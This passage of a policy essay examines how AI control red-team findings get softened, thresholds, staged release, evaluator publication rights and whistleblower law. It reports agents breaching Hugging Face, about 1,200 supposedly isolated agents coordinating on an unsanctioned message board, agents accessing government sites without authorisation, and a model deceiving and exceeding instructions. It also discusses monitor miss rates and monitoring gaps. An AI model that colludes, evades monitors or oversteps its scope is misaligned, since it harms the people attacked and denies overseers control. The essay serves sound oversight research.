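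The study is better evidence that outsiders can't tell which findings companies acted on. If companies answered each finding privately in writing, the tester would at least know, and a regulator with access to the answers could count them. Casper and his co-authors likewise favour formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

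Governments responded little more than companies did. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A company can avoid some arguments about a finding by deciding beforehand what result would stop a deployment. Stelling and colleagues describe paired thresholds. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, the company pauses unless a measure of the safeguards reaches a matching level. For example, once a model can change important code without help, the company might have to keep it out of internal use until tests show that the monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of harmful changes.

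People are more likely to agree on a fair threshold months before a launch, when nobody knows which project it will stop. Agreeing early also makes reporting a weakness less personally damaging for the tester, because colleagues can blame the rule. But a threshold encourages results that fall just short of it, like the pollution readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. A measured miss rate is harder to distort than a grade of "medium", although the tester can still influence it by choosing which attacks to try.

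All 12 developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

Even a numerical threshold leaves open who must prove that the system is on the right side of it. Suppose the limit is a 5 per cent miss rate, the red team runs 59 independent trials, and the company requires 95 per cent confidence:

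| Misses in 59 trials | Company must prove the rate is below 5% | Red team must prove the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deploy | Deploy |
| 1 to 6 | Wait | Deploy |
| 7 or more | Wait | Wait |

With six misses, the monitor failed in about 10 per cent of trials, twice the limit, but the red team still couldn't prove its case. Throughout this middle range, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

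Foam insulation struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but three separate requests failed, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that the engineers had been made to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it safe. They couldn't do this without the images. A control red team may also depend on managers for evidence, such as a monitor's records. The people who want to deploy should therefore have to prove that deployment is safe, especially when they also control the evidence.

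OpenAI took the burden of proof on itself in August 2026, while assessing a coming model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI immediately paused some work with the model. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until an update on 1 September, so a rule requiring proof of danger first could have delayed these precautions by more than three weeks.

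The burden of proof must be one a company can meet. Red teaming can't prove that a system has no weaknesses, so a rule requiring such proof would stop every launch, and executives would soon find ways around it. Requiring no misses in 59 trials is strict but achievable, though the result covers only the kinds of attack the team tried.

### A line to the board, and the European code

Executives who want to launch may also decide whether the company has met its own threshold. An internal audit team that doesn't build, sell or red-team the models can check them. It would check whether each serious finding reached the decision-maker unchanged, whether someone answered it and whether the promised repair happened, and it would report to a board committee. Such a team might have noticed that FAA headquarters wasn't following up its red team's findings. Seven of the 12 developers in the 2025 study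 scored zero on internal audit. Internal audit would run all year, unlike the annual outside audits that Illinois will require.

Internal auditors are employees too, and their pay may depend on the same company. Their advantage is that the board committee can hire them and set their pay, and that they check a record instead of making the first accusation. An auditor can report that three findings have no written answer without arguing about how dangerous the findings are.

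The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes provisions on all of this. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning severe, large-scale harms from the most advanced models, including loss of control.

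The code asks signatories to divide responsibility for these risks. A company is presumed to meet this requirement under the following arrangement:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities that create the risks, such as research or product development, own them.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That person can't also run the activities that create the risks.
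- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board or another independent body assurance that the process is adequate.

The people with these responsibilities must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A separate measure requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. In the code's examples, leaders explain the safety policy to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and reports made through internal channels lead to appropriate action. The example most relevant to the softening of findings is that companies should give staff who assess and reduce risks incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.

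The measure identifies the problem correctly but leaves the remedy to the company. Its indicators are only examples, so a company that lacks one hasn't necessarily broken the code. The measure doesn't forbid a bonus tied to a launch date or give a red team the authority to stop a deployment. Elsewhere, the code commits signatories to proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but each company judges that for itself. The division of responsibilities is more useful, because a regulator can easily check whether the executive who monitors the risks also runs product development.

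### What OpenAI paused in August and September 2026

OpenAI's public statements, some of them reported by journalists, describe several pauses and delays within two months:

| Date | What OpenAI had found | What it paused or held back |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | Its models had breached Hugging Face during testing | Some use of its most advanced models in research, then reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
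| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It needed stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and working safeguards | Its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August |
| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Open access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities |
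| Week of 21 September | AI agents had exceeded their instructions | Training of its most advanced models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | The model's release, planned for October |

The first pause followed an incident that exposed a gap in OpenAI's control measures. OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools. A control red team could have reported this gap earlier if its scope had included all such runs.

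OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But its own statement that day listed the incident first among the developments that had made the work more urgent, and described restrictions imposed immediately afterwards. Both accounts could be true if the company had already planned some of the safeguards, but it is hard to believe that the incident didn't affect the timing.

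The August tests of Astra measured its capabilities, so a bad result didn't mean that the model had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and ways to exploit them. A separate test measured whether models would attack off-limits systems instead of doing an assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but delayed parts of its development and release because such a capable model needed stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

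OpenAI's late-September decision was about the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training after disclosing that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

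This is good evidence that an internal finding can stop a launch at a large AI company only weeks before the planned date. Beaumont attributes the concerns to the company's own researchers, who evidently reported a result their employer didn't want. The finding was also unusually easy to defend. The new model did worse than the old one on the same kind of test, so nobody had to argue about whether a flaw was "medium" or "high", and customers could keep using the old model during the delay. A control weakness in an internal monitor would seldom allow such a simple comparison.

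One public case also can't show how often findings have this effect, because a company is much more likely to announce a launch it stopped than a finding it overruled. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in comments to the Science Media Centre, but wanted independent oversight of such choices and a way to find out how the company had made this one. The statements include the name of the person who explained the decision, but not who made it or whether anyone argued for launching.

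OpenAI was also giving up time to a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that its August pause came days after Anthropic insisted its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also estimated that the new monitoring's ongoing computing needs were about 20 per cent of those of the models it monitors.

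### Making a delay smaller

If a finding would delay deployment by two days instead of two months, the tester has much less reason to soften it. The delay depends on when the team reports the weakness, how long the repair takes and when deployment would otherwise begin. Let *t* be the day of the report, *r* the number of days the repair takes and *W* the planned day of deployment. The finding then adds

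max(0, *t* + *r* − *W*)

days of delay. A weakness reported 30 days before deployment that takes 20 days to repair adds nothing. The same weakness reported five days before deployment adds 15 days.

Testing early makes *t* smaller. Early versions of a model lack the final safeguards, but a company may use the same monitor for several models in a row, so a red team can attack the monitor before the next model exists. The team would then run a shorter test just before deployment to look for problems that the new model creates. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that use its own models to attack its security boundaries continuously, which would spread findings over the year instead of concentrating them before a launch. Engineers should also be rewarded for disclosing a flaw early, for the same reason Levitt and Snyder gave for rewarding managers who admit bad news.

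A company can also reserve time for repairs, for instance by ending the main test three weeks before the launch and not allowing work on new features during those weeks. If the model could otherwise have launched three weeks earlier, this costs the company roughly as much as a three-week delay, unless engineers can do other necessary work in the meantime. But the company has accepted that loss in advance, so nobody can blame it on a tester. The main difficulty is that product teams running late will want to use the reserved weeks to catch up. An executive outside the product team should have to approve this in writing.

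Staged release lets a company launch without giving everyone full access at once. In June 2026, Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the US government would have to clear customers before they could use GPT-5.6, an arrangement the Trump administration had requested. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Under such a plan, a new finding may postpone only the next stage. If a model is expected to bring in $500 million a month, and the first group of customers accounts for 60 per cent of that, holding back everyone else for a month costs $200 million.

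A company's own agents may already be in use before a public launch, so staging the launch doesn't address weaknesses in the monitors that watch them. The company has to stage internal use as well. OpenAI did this with Astra, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank. The model had to pass an alignment test before work could proceed, and it went through a restricted period before staff could use it as a coding agent.

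Temporary limits on use can be narrower still. If a monitor misses harmful changes to one database, the company can remove the agents' access to that database and let the rest of their work continue. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it considered each paused research task separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Such limits can also inconvenience users. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

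A temporary limit should stay in place until someone has tested the repair. If it expires on a set date, the engineers can wait instead of making the repair. Commercial pressure to lift the limit will grow as customers or researchers complain, so the red team should test the repair without knowing how much the limit is costing.

Making delays too small weakens engineers' incentive to build a good monitor before the red team arrives. If a flaw has no consequences for the product team, it may leave the red team to find mistakes that careful engineers would have avoided. A company could judge engineers partly on how many obvious flaws reach the red team, though they might then become less willing to help testers look. Smaller delays still seem worth having, because a missed control weakness could do far more harm than some careless engineering.

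### Fixed waiting periods

A company could also wait the same length of time before every deployment, whatever its red team finds. Dario Amodei proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay on how the law should treat the most advanced developers. In his proposal, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

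A long wait weakens the link between a finding and a delay because the company can do many repairs while it would be waiting anyway. Suppose a company would otherwise start using a new model internally on day 15, and the law makes it wait until day 75:

| Day of report | Repair time | Delay caused by the finding, no fixed wait | Delay caused by the finding, 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 20 days | 15 days | None |
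| Day 10 | 80 days | 75 days | 15 days |
| Day 60 | 30 days | Model already in use | 15 days |

In the first case, a full report does not delay the company, and a colleague who wants to start sooner gains nothing by asking the tester for a milder one. The wait also gives the team longer to search.

The drawback is that the rule delays every model, by 60 days in this example, whether or not anyone finds a weakness. A company that adopted the rule alone would fall behind its rivals, which is a reason to require it of all companies by law.

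The protection also weakens towards the end of the period. A tester who finds a serious flaw on day 70 faces almost as much pressure as they would without a fixed wait, and the flaws that take longest to repair are likely to include some of the worst. A fixed wait also creates a deadline, and drug reviewers' approvals bunched just before their deadlines. The company could require a full list of findings by the middle of the period and use the rest for repairs and a second search. It should never be able to end the wait early when the red team finds nothing, since that would again reward an empty report.

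Shorter waits protect less. Anthropic has said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. A repair that takes 20 days would still delay that research, even if the team reported the flaw on the first day. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes a voluntary process, created by the US government in June 2026, in which developers share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Thirty days would cover many repairs, but a company that is short of time can decline to take part. OpenAI, which was then limiting access to its new models, complained that the limits kept the best tools from people who needed them, including people who defend computer systems.

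In his essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. At OpenAI, an incident or a test result came before each pause, so people who resented the lost time could connect it with whoever had reported the problem. Nobody at Anthropic could blame a red teamer for the six weeks, and its testers could report weaknesses during that time without necessarily adding to the delay.

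Anthropic's pause is weaker evidence of how the company treats bad news, because its leaders chose the length and timing in advance, whereas OpenAI gave up a planned release because of what its researchers had found. Smaller-scale research also continued at Anthropic, and postponing the next model doesn't take existing ones out of use. If its red team found a weakness in the monitoring of those models in December, the company would still have to decide whether to restrict agents that its researchers were using every day.

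## Publishing findings and protecting those who report them

Outsiders would hear about a weakness like that only if the company announced it or its testers were free to do so. If testers have a right to publish, people who lose nothing from a delay can read the finding. An executive who knows that the main result will be public in a month gains little by asking for a milder version today, and a tester who rates a weakness "medium" when the evidence supports "high" risks having an outsider point it out. In the model of the tester's choice, publication raises *q*, the chance that someone traces the softening, when the tester softens grades or wording, because readers can compare those with the evidence. It hardly raises *q* when the tester quietly drops a line of attack.

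A company decides how much to show its testers, and it may show less to those who have a right to publish. Suppose a company has ten monitors, each with one serious control weakness, and a red team finds 70 per cent of the weaknesses in whatever it tests. Without a right to publish, the team tests all ten monitors but softens four findings in ten, so about 4.2 findings reach the decision-maker intact. With the right, it softens only one in ten, but the company lets it test just six monitors, so about 3.8 findings arrive intact. On these invented figures, the right to publish increases the number of intact findings only if the company cuts access by less than a third.

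According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged in a preliminary proposal that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. METR suggested that companies could share some material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. These readers could still notice if a finding's severity had been rated too low, but they couldn't warn the public unless the terms of their access allowed it.

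### Editing a report and removing secrets from it

Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. A right to remove confidential material is narrower. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 12 of 30 attempts to copy restricted files. A company with editorial control could change this to "performance varied", or block the report. A company that can only remove confidential material could strike out the figures, but readers would still learn that the monitor missed some attempts. The evaluator could then add in a redaction statement that the missing figures mattered to its conclusions.

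In practice the narrower right can have much the same effect, because the company usually decides what is secret. If it calls every miss rate confidential, readers learn that flaws exist but not whether any of them is serious.

METR has worked under both kinds of terms with Anthropic. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page. The sign-off meant that Anthropic couldn't attribute to METR a claim that METR rejected, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. Two months later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings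 depended significantly on the missing information.

A statement about a report's redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never in the report, so a reader who sees only "no redactions" might wrongly conclude that all the evidence was public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. Yet the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

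### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

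The two people said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One described two measures under discussion: company employees would watch the evaluators work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

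*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed secret details and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

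Anthropic's own reply is the firmest evidence, because the sources were anonymous and described unfinished negotiations. Anthropic keeps the right to sign off reports by the evaluators with the least experience and probably the least bargaining power, which gives it editorial control over those reports. A newcomer may well misunderstand how a model works, but that only justifies letting the company correct facts, not approve conclusions. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, is new to the work and may be subject to this rule. If so, an evaluator with commercial reasons to please Anthropic would also need its approval to publish.

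OpenAI's position is closer to a right to remove secrets combined with a redaction statement. Its weak point is the word "large", because deleting a single miss rate removes only a few characters but could change how readers judge the whole report.

The two measures would also affect the search for weaknesses. An engineer is less likely to mention a badly designed monitor while a colleague from another department listens. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would protect secrets, but so few people can do this work that each company might get a weaker team. A shorter ban, covering only people who had seen the most sensitive research, would reduce this problem.

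### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Like a control red-team exercise, this investigation of a past incident raised the problem of how much the public could see.

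OpenAI could remove any non-public information, while the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some numerical details. The redaction statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

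The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI had no formal right to demand these changes, and some of them probably made the report more accurate. But changes to emphasis and tone can also soften a finding without altering the facts, and readers can't compare the drafts to see whether this happened.

The investigators also admitted that they knew a bad experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. Their admission is direct evidence of the conflict between publication and access, though it doesn't show which passages would otherwise have been different.

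Reporting gaps in their evidence seems to have helped the investigators get more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned this selection in their first report and noted in their second that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report and finally supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A company has a reason to fill a gap in the evidence when it knows the public will otherwise read about it, though OpenAI might have shared the larger set anyway.

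The scope was a bigger limitation than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions left out whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, going back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. A control red team would want to know why nobody acted on that sighting. METR listed the excluded topics, so readers knew what was missing, but a redaction statement can't make up for leaving those questions out of the investigation.

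### The Anthropic assessment

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative.

A table in METR's report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusion.

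Some of the statistics stayed public. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 but would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

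A reader can use these numbers to argue for a lower or higher estimate. It is much harder to check METR's guess that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80 per cent, because the share depends on how staff work inside the company.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
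| Main gap | Safeguards were outside the scope | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| What readers can check | Thirty verbatim excerpts, the methods, and some dates against Hugging Face's own account | Published ranges and alternative analyses |
| What readers must take on trust | That the excerpts are typical and the analysis, much of it by AI agents, is sound | How the missing evidence affected METR's judgement |

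METR's freedom to state its conclusions still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

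In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty about whether the company might already have crossed the threshold. This was softening if Anthropic did it because of what crossing the threshold would mean, but not if it only wanted a shorter sentence. The documents don't show which reason it had. Without METR's right to publish, nobody outside would have known about the omission.

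### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues that outside evaluators should spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence, and should publish that evidence as fully as possible, not just their conclusions. Cotra says there are no settled standards, and companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could use the published evidence to form their own views on the difficult scientific judgements.

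Cotra expects three benefits from publishing findings. AI companies could learn from each other's safety work, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast development than employees do, could help write safety standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

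Publication discourages red teams from softening their findings mainly by letting other specialists judge their work. If a team publishes what it tried, how long it spent and what the monitor missed, those specialists can recognise a careless search. A strict team could then build a reputation that didn't depend on pleasing the companies it tests.

Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. The Hugging Face investigators published their methods but not their prompts or code, partly because they lacked time and had to negotiate redactions. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret their report about as well as its writers can.

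### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. As Anthropic feared, publishing a research method that makes models improve faster could speed up every competitor, including careless ones. A detailed account of a control weakness could also help a thief or a dishonest employee, and an AI system might learn about the weakness if the account ended up in its training data.

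Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

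METR takes fairly strict precautions against leaks. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by code name. Still, an evaluator that works with several rival developers is an attractive target for anyone seeking their confidential information.

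These arguments support removing technical details, but not hiding that a serious finding exists, what grade the testers gave it or whether the company has answered it. An attacker learns little from "one finding rated high, repair not yet tested". Outsiders also can't easily assess Anthropic's stated reason, because information that would accelerate a rival is commercially valuable as well as possibly dangerous, so a company that cared only about profit would give the same reason.

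Many control weaknesses become less sensitive with time, because a flaw in a monitor is much less useful to an attacker once engineers have repaired it and someone has tested the repair. The company and the red team could agree beforehand that the team may publish a full account 90 days after reporting a weakness, with an extension only if an outsider agrees that publication would still be dangerous. Software security researchers often use deadlines like this. Evidence like that in the Anthropic assessment is a harder case, because a research method that speeds up AI development remains sensitive even after a monitor is repaired. A government body or another evaluator could examine such evidence in private and publish whether it agreed with METR.

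### A government study that stayed unpublished

A public body with no product to launch may still have reasons to withhold a finding. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the unpublished red-teaming study from NIST, the US standards institute, told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

The problem may be older than that administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. One participant suspected the reason was political hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government's attention had shifted to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the explanation rests mainly on anonymous sources. The participants had also found parts of NIST's own testing framework too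 vague to be useful, and the institute may not have welcomed that criticism.

This is a single case, and the testers had no launch to delay, but it is still a reason not to give a government the only copy of a red team's findings. An evaluator that reports to a public body could keep the right to publish after a fixed period, so that both the company and the government would have to agree before a finding could be suppressed.

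### The dismissals at OpenAI

A right to publish is of little use to investigators if company staff are afraid to speak to them. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand the agents' behaviour and the data.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

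The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

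OpenAI did not explain publicly what information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, or how. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of them shared a real secret, broke a rule that others also broke, or did their job in a way that somebody disliked, or whether the three cases were alike. Neither OpenAI's silence about the details nor the researchers' belief about its motive proves whose account is right. Employers can't always publish evidence about former staff, especially if it contains the secret in question.

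The dismissals may make other employees less willing to speak up, whichever side is right. Even if OpenAI is right and the three researchers broke a clear rule for no good reason, a colleague who knows only that someone lost a job after talking to METR can't tell how serious the violation was, and may decide to say less. If the researchers are right, the colleague has even more reason to keep quiet. The researchers wrote that they feared messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

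Even a small fear of dismissal could affect the tester in the earlier invented example, for whom reporting in full cost $31,000 more than softening the report. If the tester sees a 2 per cent chance that a candid report will lead to dismissal, and puts the loss at $1 million, the expected cost of candour rises by $20,000, and the tester needs reasons worth $51,000 to report in full.

OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing anything about the three researchers. It could give staff a written list, with examples, of what they may tell an embedded evaluator, and name someone outside the product teams who must answer questions about unclear cases within a day. OpenAI should not punish an employee for following an answer that later turns out to be wrong. The evaluator should have a copy of the list, so that it knows when a researcher is silent because of policy.

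### What California's whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at companies that train the most advanced models. As enacted, its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model. The rules almost certainly cover a control red teamer on the company's payroll, but probably not a product engineer who happens to find the same flaw. As worded, they also don't cover an embedded evaluator who works for METR or Accenture, and SB 53 doesn't stop a company from withdrawing an evaluator's access after a harsh report.

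The developer may not punish covered employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

The law also protects reports only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list, so talking to METR would not by itself be a protected disclosure under SB 53. It is not known whether any of the three OpenAI researchers had also made a protected report.

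A control weakness can qualify before the model's release, because the law covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. But the law sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

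Suppose a monitor misses harmful actions by an agent that can edit only a company's internal web pages. The flaw deserves a report, but the danger is probably too small to give the tester a strong claim to legal protection. The claim would be much stronger if the same monitor watched an agent that can break into hospital networks. Most weaknesses will probably fall between these two cases, and the tester will have to guess how a court would see them.

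A tester may have an easier case if the company has misled the public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that models get around oversight. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the framework promises monitoring for all internal agents and a red team discovers that hundreds run without it, the tester could report a possible breach of the law without showing that the gap might kill 50 people. Another California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their superiors, so the product engineer might have some protection too.

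If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever uses it. The channel will do little to hide a reporter's identity on a red team of four people, where everyone knows who tested which monitor.

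These rules lower *k*, the personal cost of causing a delay, but mainly for the most serious findings and the harshest forms of punishment. A court might award damages to a tester who lost a job, but it can do little for one whose colleagues exclude them from meetings. METR argued in 2025 that companies should adopt much stronger protections to assure the public that they follow their policies even for models they haven't released. For example, a company could protect good-faith reports of any control weakness, however small, including those from contractors and embedded evaluators.

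The law also gives testers a practical reason to grade flaws candidly. A tester who rates a flaw "medium" to avoid a quarrel and later reports it to the attorney general will have to explain why the written report didn't describe a substantial danger.
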